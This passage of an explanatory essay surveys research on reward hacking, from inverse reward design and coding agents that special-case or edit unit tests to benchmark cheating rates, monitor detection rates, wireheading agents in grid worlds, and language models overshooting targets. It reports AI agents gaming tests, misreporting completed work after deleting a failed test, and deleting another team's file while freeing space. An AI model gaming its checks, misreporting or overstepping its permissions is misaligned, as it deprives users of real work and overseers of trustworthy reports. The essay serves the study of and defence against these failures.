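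### What the designer gets wrong

Inverse reward design and its 2018 successor, *Active Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the written reward works well in the training environment but may fail elsewhere. The designer's mistake is an omission that no amount of testing on a map without lava would expose. Expectation Alignment assumes that the reward works well in the environment as the supervisor imagines it, but may fail in the actual environment she wrote it for. A single test would expose her confusion about the switches, provided that she could see where the agent ended up and could tolerate that outcome.

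Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that their theorem rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one true reward. This seems too strong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M̃ as the world where the designer believes the agent will operate, so M̃ could be the supervisor's mistaken model. If the features are the end states, the method would favour weights that reward reaching the safe state, and the agent could use them in the real world. But if the features are the switches, the method would favour weights that reward pressing the left one, and the agent would end up in the unsafe state. Their objection is therefore decisive for rewards attached to actions, and for cases like the risk limit above, where even a reward for outcomes can't suit both models.

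A practical difficulty with Expectation Alignment is that an agent that knows both models could tell the supervisor she has mixed up the switches, and she could rewrite the reward. Asking her about particular states makes more sense when the models differ in hundreds of places and only a few of those differences matter.

### Less knowledge of the supervisor

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, including Sreedharan, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the agent knows exactly what the supervisor believes, and requires only a set of models that she might have. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She also wants to see the city centre, but doesn't say so because she doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the centre.

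A state that every successful route must pass through is a *bottleneck*. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the models the user might have and tries to visit every one. It asks questions only if it can't. The researchers prove that it should first ask about any bottleneck it cannot reach. If the user needs that one, no plan will satisfy her and the agent can stop asking.

On four-by-four grids, this method took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for an agent that asked about everything. On eight-by-eight grids it took about 3.2, compared with 11.6 in three of the four worlds. The researchers ran each setting only three times. The 2026 version by Tulli and colleagues adds a small user study with people who aren't AI experts. The method still assumes that users answer correctly, and it looks only for places they want the agent to visit, not those they want it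 to avoid.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, need no model of the designer's beliefs. They keep her reward and add a learned correction g to each transition:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The method trains an agent on the current reward, and a person compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy and says which she prefers. When her preference contradicts the written reward, the method mainly lowers the reward of the trajectory she rejected. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process.

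If the reference policy sometimes pressed the right switch, the supervisor would see one run end safely and another in the unsafe state. Her preference for the safe run would lower the reward for pressing left until the agent pressed right. She would not have to endorse that reward or understand the switches, but the agent would have to reach the unsafe state at least once, preferably in a simulator.

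Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four tasks known for reward hacking: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, traffic control and watering tomatoes in a grid world. By the end of training, their method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone. The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, and each result is the average of three training runs.

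A real supervisor might misread what she sees. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they approved because they thought it had succeeded. Similarly, if the supervisor sees only the press of the left switch, she will approve of a run that ended in the unsafe state.

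Lang and Forré propose attributing the approval to what the person believes happened. Her approval of the left switch would then count as evidence that she values the safe state. They prove that this can fully recover her values if the cases she judges give her beliefs varied enough to cover every combination of relevant features that can occur. The agent needs only a model flexible enough to represent her beliefs, not an exact one. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

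## A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

People who judge an agent's behaviour can misread it, as the people watching the robot hand did. When the task is to write software, a designer can use another program to judge the agent's behaviour instead.

Language models first learn to predict text, then often learn to code by being rewarded when their code passes tests. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug, and writes code. A second program runs *unit tests*, each of which gives the code an input and compares the result with an expected output. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat choices that led to a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as opposed to rewards based on the judgement of people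 or other AI models.

In this MDP, the state is the task plus everything the model has read and written so far, and an action is the next piece of text or the next command. With γ = 1, V is the probability of passing the tests, as it was the probability of success for the cauldron robot.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

The acceptable set contains the programs that do what the user asked, and the *rewarded set* contains those that pass the tests. Either set can contain programs that the other lacks.

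Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 7, 9 and 10. A function that answers "prime" only for 2 and 7 passes, although it is wrong about 3. Now suppose another test requires a particular error message for negative numbers, which the user never mentioned. A correct function with a differently worded message fails.

It is easy to write a test that accepts programs it should reject. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter existing tests so that no correct program should pass them. In one batch that the researchers checked, 8.8 per cent of the altered versions still accepted either the standard solution or a submission that left the code unchanged.

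### When cheating has the higher value

Suppose a model can approach a task in two ways. An honest attempt to solve it passes the tests with probability 0.6. *Special-casing*, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, passes with probability 0.95. Special-casing therefore has the higher V, although it never produces an acceptable program.

Now add a checker that detects special-casing with probability d, and pay 0 for detected cheating. Then

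V(special-casing) = 0.95(1 − d)

This is below 0.6 once d exceeds 1 − 0.6/0.95 = 0.368, so the checker has to catch more than 37 per cent of attempts. Harder tasks need better checkers:

| Chance that honest work passes | Detection rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0 | 100% |

Tests that reject correct programs also make cheating more attractive. Suppose 75 per cent of the model's honest programs are correct, but the tests reject one correct program in five. If incorrect programs never pass, an honest program has a 0.6 chance of passing. Fixing the tests so that they accept every correct program raises that chance to 0.75 and lowers the detection rate needed from 37 to 21 per cent. With the original tests, a checker that wrongly flags one honest program in ten raises the rate needed from 37 to 43 per cent.

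The required rate applies to each method of cheating separately. A checker that catches every edit to the tests but never detects special-casing may have a high average rate, but special-casing still has a value of 0.95.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary task, a program may pass the tests by solving the task or by cheating, and someone has to decide which. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from two established benchmarks and either changed one expected answer to a wrong one or added a second test that contradicted the first. They told the models to follow the written specification when it conflicted with the tests. No program is then in both the acceptable set and the rewarded set, so every pass counts as cheating.

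The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. On SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source software, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of tasks when the tests contained one wrong answer and in 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems from LiveCodeBench whose tests contained one wrong answer, it cheated in only 2.9 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 1 per cent under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, another OpenAI model, the stricter prompt reduced cheating from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The rates stayed above 85 per cent when the researchers removed the words "pass all tests" from the loosest prompt, so the models were probably not cheating only because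 they were following that instruction.

The benchmark measures what models do when no honest solution can pass the tests (the bottom row of the table above), not how often they cheat on tasks they could have solved. The models tested also date from 2025.

### Cheating on tasks with an honest solution

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks that an agent could shorten by, for example, skipping a verification step. The lowest cheating rate was 0 per cent. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, without reducing success at the tasks. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. This fits the calculation above, since a lower chance of honest success makes cheating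 relatively more valuable.

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests in December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The tracker and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, give these results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
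| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The uncertainty is large enough to make the order near the top unclear, but not to explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

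Gray Swan also counts behavior other than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using. A designer can't compare these percentages with those from ImpossibleBench to conclude that models have improved by a particular amount.

Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider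 any of these a robust measurement.

A similar gap appears in *Every Model Cheats*, a study of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis (2026) found that the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of prohibited behaviours and a threat of failure, reduced cheating overall from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent but increased it for four models.

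### Cheating in ordinary use

Benchmarks may contain more temptations than ordinary work does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. Someone who uses such an agent every day would see misreporting like this fairly often.

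Automated monitors probably miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and for this reason it treats the results as lower bounds.

Two collections show how varied the failures are, but neither gives a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* contains 3,607 unverified user reports. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, but we can't calculate a frequency without knowing how many sessions went well. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from AI researchers, 16 of them newly documented. The cases range from game-playing agents to physical robots. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models have not removed the old problem and can make it worse.

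### What an unhackable reward would require

A designer might ask for a proxy reward that no policy can exploit. Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues gave this idea a precise meaning in 2022. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

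It is *unhackable* if no such pair exists. The definition covers every pair of policies, whether or not either is optimal. Wang and colleagues paraphrase hackability more loosely, as meaning that optimising the proxy lowers the true reward.

To see how demanding this is, suppose the coding model has three policies, and the checker has reduced the value of special-casing to 0.3.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
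| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Special-casing | 0 | 0.3 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is unhackable if the model can only choose among these three policies, because no switch between them raises one value and lowers the other. It becomes hackable if the model can also mix them. Suppose the model works honestly on a tenth of the tasks and does nothing on the rest, so that its true value and proxy value are both 0.06. Switching from this mixture to special-casing raises the proxy value to 0.3 and lowers the true value to 0.

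The same argument applies to any positive reward for special-casing, however small. A penalty doesn't work either. Suppose special-casing has a proxy value of −0.3. A policy that works honestly on a tenth of the tasks and special-cases the rest then has a proxy value of −0.21 and a true value of 0.06. The proxy ranks this policy below doing nothing, even though the policy is actually better. So special-casing must have exactly the same proxy value as doing nothing.

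Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved more generally that when the agent can use any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies as equal. This is because both values are linear in the visit counts ρ, and two non-constant linear functions must rise in the same direction if no change raises one and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies, such as the three in the table, other unhackable proxies exist.

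This standard is too strict for most designers. Whether special-casing is worth 0.3 or −0.3, honest work is still the best policy, so a model that finds the optimum will do what the user wants. The definition matters more when training stops early, because a model that can't yet solve the tasks may gain the most reward by learning to special-case.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must convey about the designer's wishes before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it changes the simulator so that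 the tests still pass. Both steps raise its reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would probably never get a code change accepted.

In the model, each policy leads to outcomes with probabilities that depend on the environment. An outcome can be a whole trajectory, such as everything the grid agent reads and logs. The true reward r* assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward r̂ in advance, and the agent, which knows the environment perfectly, maximises it.

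Catastrophe means doing worse than a threshold V†, which must lie between two baselines, ε and V₀. The upper baseline, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or r*. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over. The lower baseline, ε, is based on an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. It equals the average of that agent's true reward plus half the standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect the agent's true reward to be close to 0, because it could rearrange the world for an arbitrary goal.

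The last ingredient is *attainability*, the highest probability with which the agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem is that an agent that scores at least V† must have a proxy with

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D/p

where I is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward, and

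D = V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))

If V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits, and the minimum depends on p as follows:

| Attainability p | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Dividing by p makes sense because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, the agent will typically go through about a million outcomes at the top of the proxy's ranking before it finds one it can reach. Any of them could be the one it finds, so the designer must make sure a large share of them are safe. If the proxy carries less information than the theorem requires, the agent's expected true reward is below V†, and the designer would have done better with an uninformed policy.

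### Doubts about the theorem's assumptions

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about a blackout that starts a second later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes in the same group have the same reward, the rewards of different groups are independent, and attainability refers to groups.

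A range of acceptable outcomes is such a group. Suppose the designer would accept any future in which the grid runs normally, and the agent can nearly always bring about one of them. Then p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. The bound no longer gives a reason to think a safe proxy is hard to write, though it doesn't prove that writing one is easy, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

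Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping may not help, because in a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more attainable than any one of them. That condition seems plausible for near-identical outcomes but not for a group as broad as "the grid runs normally", where the agent can almost always reach some of the outcomes but never all of them.

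Their estimate of how much information is needed is also doubtful. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such specifications. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a longer description of an outcome doesn't make safe ones rarer. With V† = 0.5 and ε at one in a million, D is only 9 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, ε would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The 2.3 billion bits in the table are also far less than billions of terabytes. Collecting them would still be a lot of work, because a person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so it would take over two billion choices.

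Another assumption is that the designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can attain. People have built power grids, laws and software partly so that good outcomes are easier to reach than bad ones, and ignoring this probably makes safe proxies look harder to write than they are. A further assumption is that the agent perfectly maximises a proxy that never changes. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and deploy models that no longer learn, and that such models aren't explicitly maximising anything. They leave open whether these models could behave as if they were, and whether updating the proxy during use would avert catastrophe.

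I find the theorem most useful for explaining how the danger would arise if an agent is good enough to reach unusual outcomes that nobody considered when designing its reward.

### Optimising the proxy less

A third theorem in the same paper concerns agents that optimise less hard. The agent starts from a default mix of policies P₀ and chooses a new mix P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

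where KL measures how far P has moved from P₀, and λ sets the strength of optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the proxy carries, some proxy and some λ above 0 give a better result than V₀. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law.

Developers of language models often do something similar by penalising distance from the pretrained model. Suppose that model makes a careless attempt 79 per cent of the time, works carefully 20 per cent of the time and special-cases 1 per cent of the time. These approaches pass the tests with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95, and only special-casing passes without solving the task. The best mix multiplies each starting share by exp(λ × chance of passing) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

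| λ | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 56% | 39% |
| 10 | 81% | 22% |
| 20 | 94% | 1% |

The pass rate keeps rising while the share of tasks solved rises and then collapses. A developer who sees only the pass rate can't tell where to stop, and the theorem doesn't give the right λ.

### What each remedy does to the rewarded set

*Hidden tests* remove programs that fit only the visible tests. If a special-cased program has a 0.95 probability of passing the visible tests and, having passed them, a 0.1 probability of passing the hidden ones, its value falls from 0.95 to 0.095. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, though this was nearly guaranteed, since a model can't match a wrong answer it can't see. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks. Good programs can still fail hidden tests, and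 a model is less likely to meet an unstated requirement when it can't see the tests that check for it.

Making the tests visible but read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from changing the rewarded set by editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but models could still special-case them.

*Graded rubrics* replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for several qualities, usually from a person or another language model. A good program that fails one badly written test can then still earn most of the reward, but so can a bad program that looks good. Suppose honest work scores 0.9 on the rubric and special-casing 0.2, and the rubric has weight w against 1 − w for the tests. Honest work has the higher value if

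0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.95(1 − w) + 0.2w

which means that w must exceed one third. If the model learns to present special-cased code so well that it scores 0.6, w must exceed 54 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained against an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

*Checks on the process* base the reward on the trajectory instead of the finished program, so the same code can earn 1 or 0 depending on how the model produced it. They can exclude edited tests and copied answers that no test of the final program would reveal. Trajectories often contain evidence of cheating, and in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* 72 per cent of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while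 extra hidden tests added little.

Cheating is harder to detect on complex tasks. In ImpossibleBench, monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks. In the earlier example, a detection rate of 65 per cent makes special-casing worth 0.33, so honest work has the higher value only if its chance of passing is above 0.33. These detection rates also come from models that hadn't trained against the monitors. If developers give detected cheating a reward of 0 during training, only the cheating methods that the monitor misses still earn a reward.

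An agent also needs something acceptable to do when it can't solve the task. Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by flagging the task for a person, which cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. In training, a designer could reward each such honest report with, say, 0.5. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, special-casing has an expected reward of 0.475, slightly less than reporting. But the model would then also give up on every task where its chance of passing honestly is below one half, unless the designer rewards only reports that turn out to be justified.

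## A maze-solving agent that can reset its own needs

A coding agent that special-cases its tests may be maximising V. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a shortcut worth much less than doing the task, yet almost none of them learned the task.

The main task is DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of the grid. The task's only reward is 1 − 0.9t/640, for reaching the goal at step t. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so Metoyer added a second reward to guide it.

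### A reward for relieving needs

The agent has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or opening a door lowers the matching need to 0. The *drive* D combines the three needs, and the reward for a step is the fall in drive:

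D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r = D(before the step) − D(after the step)

D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key immediately would give a reward of about 0.25, and a step that relieves no need gives a reward slightly below 0 because the needs grow.

In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent a reset action that sets all three needs to 0. The agent earns the full 0.75 if it uses this action on the first step. Tampering with one's own reward signal is called *wireheading*.

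### The case for need-based rewards

The idea comes from biology. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state, such as its temperature and glucose level, and an ideal setpoint, and defines reward as the reduction in drive. Pires and colleagues restate the problem as steering a stock to a target.

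Over three steps, the discounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃

The terms cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, though not completely. The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises its return by keeping every later drive small. Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that, with discounting, seeking reward and staying close to the setpoint are the same objective. With γ = 1, the return is D₀ − D₃, so an animal could let its temperature reach a dangerous level in between without reducing its return.

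They add that the result holds only if the animal estimates relief without bias. Saccharin tastes as though it will relieve hunger but contains no calories, so an animal that relies on taste will seek it even though it doesn't relieve hunger.

A 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, proposes extending the framework to AI and autonomous robots. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded goals make agents safer by reducing the incentive for extreme actions. For example, if too much food is as bad as too little, an agent gains nothing by collecting food without limit.

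### Why relief can never earn more than 0.75

The same equation gives Metoyer's ceiling. Drives are never negative, so everything after D₀ on the right-hand side cannot increase the total. The return from relief is therefore at most D₀ = 0.75, however long the episode lasts. The proof still applies after a reset, because a reset sets the next D to 0, which is an allowed value.

Repeated resets don't help. With g = 1/160, each need grows to 0.0625 in the ten steps after a reset, and the drive rises to 0.012. The agent loses 0.012 in reward over those steps, and another reset only recovers that loss.

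An episode that never reaches the goal therefore has a return of at most 0.75. If some route to the goal has a higher return, every optimal policy for that layout reaches the goal.

Metoyer tested this on 200 layouts of DoorKey and 200 of KeyCorridor, a similar task in which the agent unlocks a door to reach a ball. A search found the shortest solution to each layout, and a replay measured that solution's full return with γ = 0.99. The longest of these DoorKey solutions takes 26 steps. An agent that resets first and then follows it gets about 0.74 from the goal after discounting and nearly 0.75 from relief, or about 1.48 in total.

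In every setting where Metoyer trained agents with the reset, the best route that solved the maze had a return of at least 1.46 on every sampled layout, almost twice the ceiling. That route used the reset once or twice, but the reset adds little to the return of an agent that solves the maze, because the key and the door already relieve its needs. On a smaller grid that Metoyer solved exactly, the reset raised the best return by only 0.012 with g = 1/160.

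The closest case was DoorKey without a reset and with very fast growth, g = 1/20. The shortest route failed to beat 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once along the way beat 0.75 on all of them.

### What the trained agents did

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. PPO can also rescale the differences between actual and expected outcomes within each batch of experience, which is called normalisation. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting, for 2 million steps per agent. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in the last tenth of training.

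| Task and growth rate | Normalised? | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Solved with task reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

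In DoorKey, 2 of 80 agents solved the task with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The need reward helped a lot at the slower growth rate, as long as the agent couldn't satisfy its needs directly.

These agents acted almost at random, rather than pressing the reset obsessively as the term "wireheading" suggests. Choosing evenly among the seven actions would mean pressing the reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent at the slower growth rate and 19 to 27 per cent at the faster one. They picked up the key in most DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When Metoyer replayed them on the 200 layouts, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the possible relief and almost nothing from the goal.

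Some agents without the reset failed in another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up to relieve the same need. With normalisation, none of the 20 DoorKey agents did this at g = 1/160, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Unlike the bicycle agent that rode in circles for a net gain in reward, these agents were losing reward, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. Nine such agents, trained at g = 1/20, had an average return of −0.94.

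### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for each reset, in DoorKey with g = 1/160 and normalisation:

| Cost per reset | Agents that solved the task | Share of steps spent on the reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task with a reset penalty of 0.1. On the small grid, the optimal policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, which fits the jump between 0.01 and 0.1.

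The penalty's effect on an agent that acts at random could also explain the jump. Such an agent resets on one step in seven, so over a long episode its total discounted penalty is about 14 times the penalty for one reset. At 0.01 per reset, the total is 0.14, and the agent keeps most of its relief. At 0.1, the total is 1.4, almost twice the maximum value of relief. Metoyer didn't test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

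### Why learning stalled

The reset probably removes the hints that made the need reward useful. Picking up the key earns about 0.25 at the start of an episode, but only about 0.004 ten steps after a reset, with g = 1/160. An agent that resets every few steps therefore learns little from picking up the key or opening the door, and has to rely on the task reward.

This can explain the failures in DoorKey without normalisation, where agents with only the task reward never learned either. It can't explain the other failures, where agents did worse with the resettable need reward than with no need reward. With normalisation, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey from the task reward alone and all 20 learned KeyCorridor. With the resettable need reward, only 1 learned DoorKey and none learned KeyCorridor.

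Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. A nearly random agent with a reset already gets most of the available relief, so the agent mainly learns from the need reward when to press the reset. Each press brings an immediate reward, while the agent rarely reaches the goal. Normalisation scales all rewards to the frequent ones from the reset, so occasionally reaching the goal may have little influence on the policy.

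The training logs are consistent with this. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 30,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed the task, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success rate fell, so most never acquired the skill in the first place.

### What the study leaves open

The experiments cover two small grid worlds and one algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings. PPO includes a bonus for varied actions, and Metoyer didn't change its size. This could matter a lot, because the failed agents acted almost as randomly as possible. A different algorithm, or PPO with a smaller bonus, might learn the task. The training code also missed door openings in the first episode of each parallel copy of the environment, with unknown effects.

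Metoyer's check on solving routes, made after the experiments, assumes an agent that can see the whole grid. The real agents saw only part of it, and Metoyer didn't work out their optimal policy. This probably doesn't matter in DoorKey at g = 1/160, because the normalised agents trained without the reset had the same limited view and typically solved the maze in about 20 steps, which is worth about 0.8 from the goal alone. Agents with the reset could have done the same by never pressing it.

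Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before the relevant experiments, and 9 of them failed. One failed hypothesis was a formula for predicting which agents would keep picking up the key. Another was that agents form this habit before they find the goal. If so, starting agents near the goal should have prevented the habit, but 10 of 20 agents still developed it, compared with 9 of 20 without that change. Reporting these failures makes the study more credible, though the only evidence of when the predictions were written is Metoyer's own statement.

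### A safe optimum is not enough

Metoyer's results don't refute the argument for bounded rewards. Pihlakas argued that such rewards reduce the *incentive* for extremes, and the ceiling does remove any incentive to abandon the maze. The failure comes at the last step from intention to behaviour, where the agent learns a different policy from the one that maximises V.

The agents kept their average drive low (at most about 0.04), as Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts from the need reward. A stable internal state is close to an animal's real objective, but the needs of Metoyer's agents were only a proxy for progress through the maze, and the reset let the agents meet those needs without making progress.

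Pihlakas found a similar gap in a grid world with no reset. When more food was always better, DQN, a standard learning algorithm, scored 19.9, the same as a set of hand-written rules. When the agent also lost points for having too little or too much food, DQN scored about −91 on layouts that changed between episodes, no better than random moves. The hand-written rules scored 8.2, so a good policy existed and was simple enough to write down. The scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, and longer training might have helped.

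### Language models asked to hold a level

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also drifted at random. It earned 1 point per unit added and lost 10 points per unit of distance from the target whenever the level was more than 10 units away. Nobody trained the models on these rewards, which appeared only as text in the conversation.

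Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly succeeded when they had one level to manage. When they had two independent levels, both models sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, which earned 325 points on a step when the penalty was over 100,000. It finished 10,978 units above the target.

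In another test, the models had to increase two totals evenly, adding at most 10 units per step across both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 into the same total for the last 90 steps. A hint about balance in the instructions improved results but didn't prevent such failures. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, reports that models usually didn't recover once they had started to fail.

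Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising without limit or be copying the pattern of their own recent answers. Copying seems the better explanation for the run that ended at 10,978. Nothing capped the amount the model could add, so a maximiser would have chosen an enormous number immediately instead of going up by 5 at a time.

Anthropic found that when frontier models fail on tasks that need long reasoning or many actions, their errors tend to be incoherent rather than systematic. This also weakens the case that the runaway levels are evidence of a hidden drive to maximise. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran ten tests on each of two models that developers have long since surpassed, and they published examples of failure rather than overall rates. The tests show that a language model can understand a target and still run far past it, but not how often current models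 do so.

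## An agent told to reach a range instead of a maximum

Most of the agents described so far went wrong while maximising a number. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that have no number to maximise. Instead, the designer gives the agent acceptable ranges of outcomes, called *aspirations*. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

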